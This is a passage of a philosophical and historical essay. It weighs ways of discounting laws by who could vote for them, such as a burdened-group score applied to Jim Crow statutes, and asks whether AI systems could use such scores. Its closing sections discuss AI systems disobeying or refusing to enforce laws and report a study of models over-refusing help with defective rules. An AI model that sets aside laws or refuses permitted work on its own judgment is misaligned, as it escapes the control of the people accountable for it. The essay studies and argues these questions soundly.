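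Defenders of the theorem have proved versions with weaker assumptions, including some that allow for voters who influence one another. Those versions can handle mild correlation between votes, but they cannot make a majority reliable when most voters are more likely to be wrong than right. Another objection is that if the theorem did apply, anyone who lost a vote in a large electorate would have a strong reason to conclude that the majority was right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Black Arkansans would then have had to treat segregation's popularity among voters as evidence against their own experience of segregated trains.

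### Who belongs in the denominator

Before people can vote on who belongs in $A$, the formula's denominator, someone has to decide who may take part in that vote. A second vote on that question would raise the same problem, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan made this difficulty, known as the boundary problem, prominent in 1983.

Arrhenius uses Northern Ireland to illustrate the problem of deciding who should get a vote in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. A referendum on its future could include voters in Northern Ireland alone or in the whole United Kingdom. An old-style Unionist, who wants Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, thinks the whole kingdom should decide, but an Irish nationalist regards those boundaries as a kind of gerrymander. Both can be committed democrats. Americans had a similar dispute over whether a state's voters or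 the nation's should decide how the state treated its Black residents.

Since no vote can settle who belongs in $A$, some other principle must. One option is to include everyone subject to the law, meaning everyone it coerces or places under a duty. Another is to include everyone the law affects. The two give different results even for a railway law. As the courts read it, Louisiana's Separate Car Act covered only journeys within the state. A visitor from Ohio who took a train between two Louisiana towns was subject to it, while New York investors who had to pay for extra cars were only affected by it.

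Counting everyone affected is appealing because it includes people whom a law harms from a distance, such as those living downstream of a factory in another state. But it is hard to identify those people before knowing what legislators might decide, and legislators' decisions depend partly on who can vote. Robert Goodin, another political theorist, argued that a consistent version would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. That points towards giving almost everyone in the world a say in everything, in which case every law in history would receive a weight near zero.

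Counting everyone subject to the law is therefore the better choice for the formula, but it needs a limit, because otherwise the visitor from Ohio would have a claim to vote in Louisiana. Christiano offers a basis for one by arguing that people have a claim to an equal say when nearly all their basic interests depend on one another's, as they usually do among the residents of a modern state. A visitor does not have that kind of stake in Louisiana's laws.

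Children are subject to the law too, and leaving them out of $A$ requires a principle about who is competent to vote. Defenders of literacy tests also appealed to competence. Mill wanted every competent adult to have a vote but thought educated people should have more than one. Estlund objects that any test of political competence is likely to favour people from similar backgrounds, whose shared biases may undo the benefit of their knowledge. That is a good reason to draw the line at adulthood, which everyone reaches at the same age, rather than at a skill that the state can withhold from some people by underfunding their schools.

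The boundary problem matters little for Jim Crow laws. Black residents were subject to the laws, the laws affected them, and they had as much at stake as anyone else in the state, so they belong in $A$ under any of these principles.

### Groups that always lose

A group with full voting rights can still lose every vote if society is divided into two blocs that vote as units and the group is the smaller one. The larger bloc may intend no harm and sincerely believe that it is treating the minority well. Black voters in Texas or Tennessee could have been in this position under a full franchise.

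Christiano thinks it violates public equality when a minority always loses, because its members have no real means of influencing the law. The majority's decisions then lose authority, at least over that minority. His remedies include partial self-government for the minority and strong rights to consultation.

The legal scholar John Hart Ely wanted judges to leave most policy choices to legislatures but to protect the democratic process itself, by stopping a majority from taking away the vote or free speech. He also built on a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court decision, which suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" could stop ordinary politics from protecting them. In normal politics, a group that loses one vote can find allies for the next, but prejudice can make other groups refuse an alliance that would benefit them.

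Lani Guinier, a legal scholar and former civil rights lawyer, focused on voting rules. Suppose a county has 700 white and 300 Black voters and elects five commissioners, and each voter may give one vote to each of five candidates. If the two groups vote as blocs, the white bloc's five candidates get 700 votes each and win every seat. Guinier favoured cumulative voting, which lets people give several of their votes to one candidate. The 300 Black voters could then give one candidate 1,500 votes. White voters have 3,500 votes, too few to put five candidates above that total, so Black voters are sure of at least one seat, even though the electorate is equally broad under both rules.

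One commissioner can speak and bargain but may still lose every vote by four to one. Guinier therefore also considered rules that require more than a simple majority, which can give a minority a veto. But a veto can protect bad laws as well as block them. A white minority in Mississippi, for example, could have used one to keep segregation in place.

Defenders of majority rule reply that losing, even repeatedly, is not an injustice in itself. Waldron gives the example of Bolsheviks in the United States, who always lost without anyone wronging them. He thinks a majority is tyrannical only when its decision is wrong and the people whose rights it violates are also the ones who voted against it. This should be rare where people take rights seriously, because members of the same group will then disagree with each other. Many women oppose abortion rights, for example, and many men support them.

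Nearly all the white members of the Arkansas House supported the state's separate coach law, and nearly all the Black members opposed it. The law closely fits Waldron's description of tyranny. He says racial injustice of this kind should cause the most concern, so his reply does not excuse the law.

Another reply is that the alternatives to majority rule are usually worse. Christiano doubts that giving power to an even smaller group would reliably protect a minority, and cites research finding that strong democracies protect basic rights better than authoritarian states do. A minority cannot count on courts either, as Williams v. Mississippi and Giles v. Harris showed. This is a good defence of democracy as a system of government, but a much weaker reason to give full weight to a particular law that one group always opposed and was always outvoted on.

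### Which weighting each argument supports

| Argument | For authority | For evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal say (Waldron, Christiano) | A threshold, or a separate answer for each person | Neither supports nor opposes a discount |
| Service to the people governed (Raz) | No weighting by breadth | A weak sign that a law is sound, if the new voters include those it affects |
| A fuller record of preferences | No weighting by breadth | A discount when the missing voters differ from the rest |
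| Condorcet's theorem | No weighting by breadth | No weighting by breadth, since only the number of voters matters |
| Permanently outvoted minorities | Less authority over the group that always loses, even at a breadth of 1 | A discount on what the law reveals about that group's wishes |

The boundary problem supports no weighting of its own, but it does require anyone who uses the formula to defend a choice of $A$.

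None of these arguments supports using the fraction to measure how strongly a law binds people. It is easier to defend as a rough way to discount a law as evidence of people's preferences, where a researcher can correct it with other information about who was missing from the electorate. The arguments from equal standing and from outvoted minorities both depend on which people had a say, so the burdened-group test is a better starting point for them than the size of the electorate.

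## Do other ways of discounting law do better, and how could an AI system use them?

The burdened-group test discounts a law if the people it burdens could not vote for its makers. This works much better than weighting laws by the breadth of the franchise, because it discounts the segregation laws passed after 1900 and the Chinese Exclusion Act but spares Britain's laws against slavery. It fails when a group can vote but is outnumbered, and someone has to decide whom each law burdens. Three other tests are whether a law survived under broader electorates, whether it was later repealed, and whether it meets a minimum standard of human rights, but they owe much of their apparent success to hindsight. An AI system could reasonably use a burdened-group score when inferring what people value, but the score is not a good enough reason to disobey a law.

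### Scoring the people a law burdens

A simple version of the test, again a reconstruction, compares the burdened group with everyone else:

$$\text{burdened-group score} = \frac{E_B / B}{E_O / O}$$

$B$ is the number of adults the law burdens, and $E_B$ is how many of them could vote. $O$ and $E_O$ are the corresponding figures for all other adults. A score of 0 means nobody in the burdened group could vote, and 1 means its members could vote as freely as other adults. A law that burdens everyone about equally, such as a ban on theft, keeps its full weight.

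In the invented state of 1,000 adults, 20 of 400 Black adults and 270 of 600 white adults are registered to vote. A segregation law's burdened-group score is the Black registration rate divided by the white rate, or 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11. If 260 white women then register, franchise breadth nearly doubles, but the burdened-group score falls to 0.06.

The table applies the formula to the Louisiana and Mississippi rolls. For the years before women could vote, it counts only men, which hardly affects the ratio.

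| Law | Burdened group | Share of group registered | Share of others registered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana civil rights act, 1869 | White residents (disputed) | 48% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Louisiana Separate Car Act, 1890 | Black residents | nearly all, on paper | nearly all, on paper | about 1 |
| Mississippi segregation laws just after 1892 | Black residents | 6% | 57% | 0.11 |
| Louisiana constitution, 1898 | Black residents | about 9% | about 45% | about 0.2 |
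| Louisiana Act 579, 1956 | Black residents | about a third | about three-quarters | 0.44 |

With a cut-off of one half, the test classifies every law in the table correctly except the Separate Car Act. But the civil rights act and Act 579 have similar scores, and the civil rights act scores as low as 0.52 only if white people's loss of a privilege counts as a burden.

The burdened-group test improves on breadth weighting most for laws passed after 1900. White women's votes added weight to North Carolina's segregation laws of 1921 and Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924, but under the burdened-group test those votes raise the denominator and lower the laws' scores.

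Outside segregation, the test gives the right result for eleven of the fourteen laws from the earlier comparison. The weighting was right on three or four at a cut-off of 0.3, and giving every law full weight was right on nine. The Chinese Exclusion Act and South Africa's apartheid acts score close to zero because the people they targeted had almost no votes. Public Law 503, which enforced the removal of Japanese Americans, scores low because most of the adults affected could not become citizens. The Swiss vote of 1971 that enfranchised women took away only men's monopoly of the vote, and men could vote on it. The 1959 vote in which men refused to enfranchise women burdened women and scores zero.

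Britain's acts against slavery burdened slave traders and slave owners, who had votes, seats and allies in Parliament. Many owners living in the colonies could not vote, nor could women who owned slaves, but owners as a group were far better represented than ordinary Britons. The test can also separate one part of a law from another. The "apprenticeship" clauses of the 1833 act score zero because they burdened freed people who had no vote, while abolition itself keeps its weight. The test can likewise separate Social Security's pensions from its exclusion of farm and domestic workers.

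The Thirteenth Amendment is a harder case because most American slave owners lived in states that had no members in the Congress that approved it. On a literal reading of the test, the amendment fails. It passes if the test counts the Southern legislatures that ratified it in 1865, or if seceding counts as giving up one's vote. The Fourteenth Amendment raises the same difficulty. The test is clearly wrong only about the Defense of Marriage Act, which passes because gay and lesbian citizens could vote.

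The result of eleven out of fourteen makes the test look somewhat better than it is, because it is easier to pick the burdened group for each law when one already knows how the law was later judged.

### Where the burdened-group test fails

A group can vote freely and still be outvoted, and weighting a law by the breadth of its electorate doesn't correct for this. Arkansas and Kentucky passed their separate coach laws while Black men were still voting, so those laws score close to 1 and are barely discounted.

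A rule that discounted laws opposed by the burdened group's own representatives would discount the coach bill, but also abolition and the Civil Rights Act. Nearly all the Black members of the Arkansas House opposed the coach bill, which is strong evidence of what their constituents wanted. But slave owners' allies also opposed abolition, and most Southern members of Congress opposed the Civil Rights Act. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to judge whether the burden was fair, and the rule was supposed to avoid that judgement.

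The test also has trouble with people who can never vote for a law's makers. Children score zero on every law about children, whether it lets parents hit them or requires parents to send them to school. People abroad score zero on every immigration limit, so the test would discount the harsh quotas of 1924 and any milder limit that replaced them. Foreign companies cannot vote either, and a careless version of the test would give them an excuse to ignore pollution rules.

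Disputes over whom a law burdens are harder to settle. As written, the Racial Integrity Act restricted white people's choice of spouse. In Plessy v. Ferguson, the Supreme Court denied that separate train cars marked Black passengers as inferior. An abortion ban burdens women, but many of its supporters would say that legal abortion burdens the unborn, who could not vote under any franchise.

The burdened-group test is also harder to apply when a law's wording is neutral. As written, Mississippi's list of disqualifying crimes burdens people convicted of theft or forgery. Identifying Black residents as the target requires knowing why the delegates of 1890 chose those crimes. Voter figures are not enough for this, so the test needs much the same evidence as the courts' test of purpose.

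An AI system would face this difficulty too. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that a system able to tell a law's purpose from its wording must already be capable of moral or social reasoning. Getting a system to follow the spirit of the law is then the same problem as giving it good values, which law was meant to make easier. Identifying whom a neutrally worded law targets takes the same kind of reasoning.

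### Survival, repeal and human rights

A survival rule would give a law the weight of the broadest electorate that could have repealed it and did not. This raises the scores of laws that last, including the laws against slavery, which start low, but also bad laws such as the Chinese Exclusion Act. That act starts at 0.37 and rises to 0.55 because the Congress elected in 1940 left it in force. The next Congress, with an effective breadth of only 0.33, repealed it.

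A law's survival is weak evidence that voters approve of it, since they may never get a chance to reject it, as with Mississippi's list of crimes. Federal courts ended many segregation laws, so no later electorate had to decide whether to keep them. Survival also provides no evidence yet about a law passed last year.

A repeal rule discounts laws that a country later rejected on principle. It classifies all fourteen of the earlier laws correctly, but only because the comparison defined "condemned" as later rejected on principle. Countries also reverse good laws. The Separate Car Act, for example, reversed Louisiana's civil rights act of 1869. Counting only reversals by a broader electorate would not help, since the Separate Car Act had greater formal breadth than the 1869 act.

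A human-rights floor rejects any law that violates certain basic rights, regardless of the electorate behind it. The obvious text to use is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. It calls for equality before the law, equal suffrage and marriage without racial limits, so it would reject the apartheid acts and nearly every Jim Crow law while allowing abolition and women's suffrage. It is less clear about Chinese exclusion, because it gives nobody a right to enter another country, and it does not mention same-sex marriage.

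The floor matches present-day judgement well because people with broadly modern views about equality wrote it. It doesn't help with most legislation, such as a tax or a licensing rule, because such laws violate no basic right. Someone also has to choose the text and interpret it. Kolt and colleagues note that the original "constitution" of Anthropic's Claude, a document of principles used to train the model, drew on the Universal Declaration, while the revised version does not.

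### What the rules would have shown in 1900

All four rules look better in hindsight than they would have when they were needed. The table applies each rule to three Louisiana and federal laws, using what people could have known in 1900. The human-rights floor did not exist yet, so the table uses the U.S. Constitution, as the Supreme Court then read it, in its place.

| Rule, applied in 1900 | Louisiana civil rights act, 1869 | Separate Car Act, 1890 | Chinese Exclusion Act, 1882 |
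|---|---|---|---|
| Burdened-group test | Keep, narrowly | Keep | Discount |
| Survival under broader electorates | No credit, since it did not last | Keep at its original weight | Keep |
| Later repeal | Discount | Keep | Keep |
| Rights floor | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The repeal rule gives the wrong answer for all three laws. By 1900 the South had spent two decades undoing Reconstruction, and Congress had renewed Chinese exclusion. The rights floor would not have helped against segregation, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1896, with one dissent, that separate railway cars were consistent with the Fourteenth Amendment.

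None of these rules discounts the Separate Car Act, but the burdened-group test would have applied to the segregation laws Louisiana passed next. By March 1900 the state's voter rolls were almost entirely white, so anyone who checked them could have concluded that new segregation laws were no evidence of what Black residents wanted.

The test would also have discounted laws that burdened women, at a time when most legislators saw nothing wrong with excluding women from the vote. This is some evidence that the test does more than fit judgments people had already made. But it would also have discounted limits on women's working hours, which many women reformers wanted.

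The harder problem is judging laws in force today. A rule built to detect Jim Crow laws will be good at finding racial disenfranchisement, but the current laws that people condemn in 2100 may have some other fault. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), which argues against training AI on people's combined preferences, reports that 67 countries still criminalise consensual same-sex activity and that parents may legally hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions. Gay adults can generally vote wherever other adults can, so the criminal laws pass the burdened-group test. Children can't vote, so the laws on hitting them score zero, but so do the laws on schooling. Researchers could reduce the hindsight problem by fixing their definitions in advance and testing them on laws they had not used to build the rule, but they can't test a rule on moral judgements that nobody has made yet.

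### Unjust laws and law-following AI

Kolt and colleagues, who support using law to guide AI, hold that a well-aligned system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as an extractive tax that harms most of the population, or one that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. They cite John Hart Ely on the powerless minority, which brings them close to the burdened-group test, but they raise the case as a question and do not propose a rule.

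Kolt and colleagues also see serious risks in letting AI systems choose which laws to follow. Such discretion could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. Prosecutors and judges already exercise similar discretion, so the problem is not unique to AI, and Kolt and colleagues think that systems that never resisted a law might create even harder problems. They suggest international human rights as one response.

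Their clear cases are clear partly because of when they are writing. In 1900, a system told to reject racial discrimination as the courts defined it would have accepted segregated railway cars.

In their 2025 case for law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues want AI systems to obey the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, and they leave open which other laws to include. They accept that immoral acts can be legal and sometimes compulsory, but they argue that law in a republic has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, and certainly more than values that AI developers pick. One reason they give is that a bill must pass through bodies chosen by "different electorates", so new laws need wide agreement. They also point to judicial review.

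Neither a second legislative house nor the courts did much for Black Southerners. Both houses of a Southern legislature answered to electorates that excluded the same people, so requiring a second house's approval gave no one new a say. The courts ruled against Henry Williams in 1898 and Jackson Giles in 1903. The comparison with developers may still hold, since a company choosing values for a machine in 1900 would probably have chosen segregation too.

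O'Keefe and colleagues also consider how a system should act when the law is unclear. A system that relies on its own reading may reach unorthodox conclusions and destabilise the legal order by acting on them, whereas predicting how a court would rule gives it a human authority to follow. In Alabama in 1903, a system reasoning for itself might have concluded that the Fifteenth Amendment overrode the state's registration scheme, while one that correctly predicted the Supreme Court's ruling would have expected Giles to lose. But they add that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop.

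Kazeev and Phan separate the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, and point out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms. So no measure of the electorate is enough to judge a law, because even a law with a perfect score for process could be a bad one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill to argue similarly that enacting a principle as law does not show it to be just.

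Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. By lawfulness they mean supporting rules that officials apply predictably and impersonally, which doesn't require obeying every statute. This standard would rule out helping a registrar who judged white and Black applicants differently, but not helping a railway enforce the Separate Car Act, which it could apply consistently. Honesty would sometimes help, since they think a system should not assert a falsehood even when a law demands it. For example, it should not record that a literate applicant had failed a reading test.

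### Using a score to infer values

A score is easiest to defend when it is used to weight evidence, as Nay's proposal requires, because a researcher can compare several rules and correct mistakes later.

Building on the burdened-group score, an AI system could do better than discount each law by a single number. It could judge separately what a law shows about each group's wishes. North Carolina's toilet law of 1913 is reasonable evidence of what white voters wanted or tolerated but almost no evidence of what Black workers wanted. The system could learn about the excluded group from that group's petitions, lawsuits, speeches and protest meetings. Henry Demas's speech against the Separate Car Act is better evidence of Black Louisianans' wishes than the act is, whatever weight the act gets.

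Few states kept voter rolls good enough to score each law by group, and people often disagree about which group a law burdens. Discounting statutes would also leave other sources of the same reasoning in place. Kolt and colleagues note that language models' training data already include large collections of court decisions, legislation and legal treatises. If developers discounted a segregation statute but left in the opinions upholding it and the textbooks explaining it, the model would still absorb much of that reasoning.

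The original weighting would hardly distinguish between laws passed recently in democracies, because almost every adult citizen can vote. The burdened-group test would still give less weight to laws about non-citizens, prisoners and children. That seems right because those laws reveal little about what these groups want, but the lower weight does not imply that the laws are bad.

### Using a score to disobey a law

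One argument for letting AI systems disobey some laws is that full obedience would have made segregation stricter. Under the Separate Car Act, a ticketing system that followed the law would have assigned passengers by race on every train, without the lapses and quiet exceptions that human staff allow. Kolt and colleagues warn that legislators wrote most laws expecting only partial enforcement, so perfect enforcement by AI could be harmful. If a system refused to apply a law because of the law's published score, outsiders could at least check that reason, which they couldn't do with a developer's private moral views.

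But a score is a poor basis for deciding when to disobey a law. The Separate Car Act passes the burdened-group test, so a system using that test would have kept assigning seats by race. The test also gives its lowest scores to many laws that should be obeyed, including bans on selling alcohol to children. People who wanted to escape a law would have a strong reason to argue about who it burdened and whether that group could vote. And because many copies of one system would apply the same score, whoever set the cut-off could stop systems from following a law across much of an economy. O'Keefe and colleagues worry similarly about a single judge whose interpretation would bind every law-following system at once.

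Refusing to help enforce a law is less drastic than helping someone break it. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as the fallback when a system cannot meet all its constraints. But refusal can also be illegal. Louisiana's act, for example, set fines for company directors who refused to separate passengers.

Current models tend instead to refuse to help people get around rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports a test of 18 configurations of models available in early 2026, using 1,290 requests for help in breaking rules. About a fifth of the rules were made by governments. Most of the rules were unjust, absurd, illegitimate, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception, and the rest were sound rules used as a control. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests to get around the defective rules. They engaged with the reason the rule was defective in 57.5 per cent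 of cases, so recognising a bad rule often did not lead them to help. Telling such a model that a law had a low score might therefore change its explanation more than whether it helps.

The design of that experiment also shows how hard it would be to write a rule for when to disobey. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases in which a politically moderate, impartial person would immediately agree that the rule was unjust. That standard is sensible for testing a model, but a panel of moderate white Southerners in 1900 would have excluded the Separate Car Act as too debatable.

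More modestly, an AI system could treat a low score as a reason to examine a law more closely, as Murray proposes for policies with a discriminatory past. It could tell its operator that the people the law burdens had no vote on it, and leave the decision to someone who can be held responsible. In 1900 that person would usually have been a white official or a railway manager, so the warning might have changed nothing, but it would have recorded the exclusion each time the law was applied.
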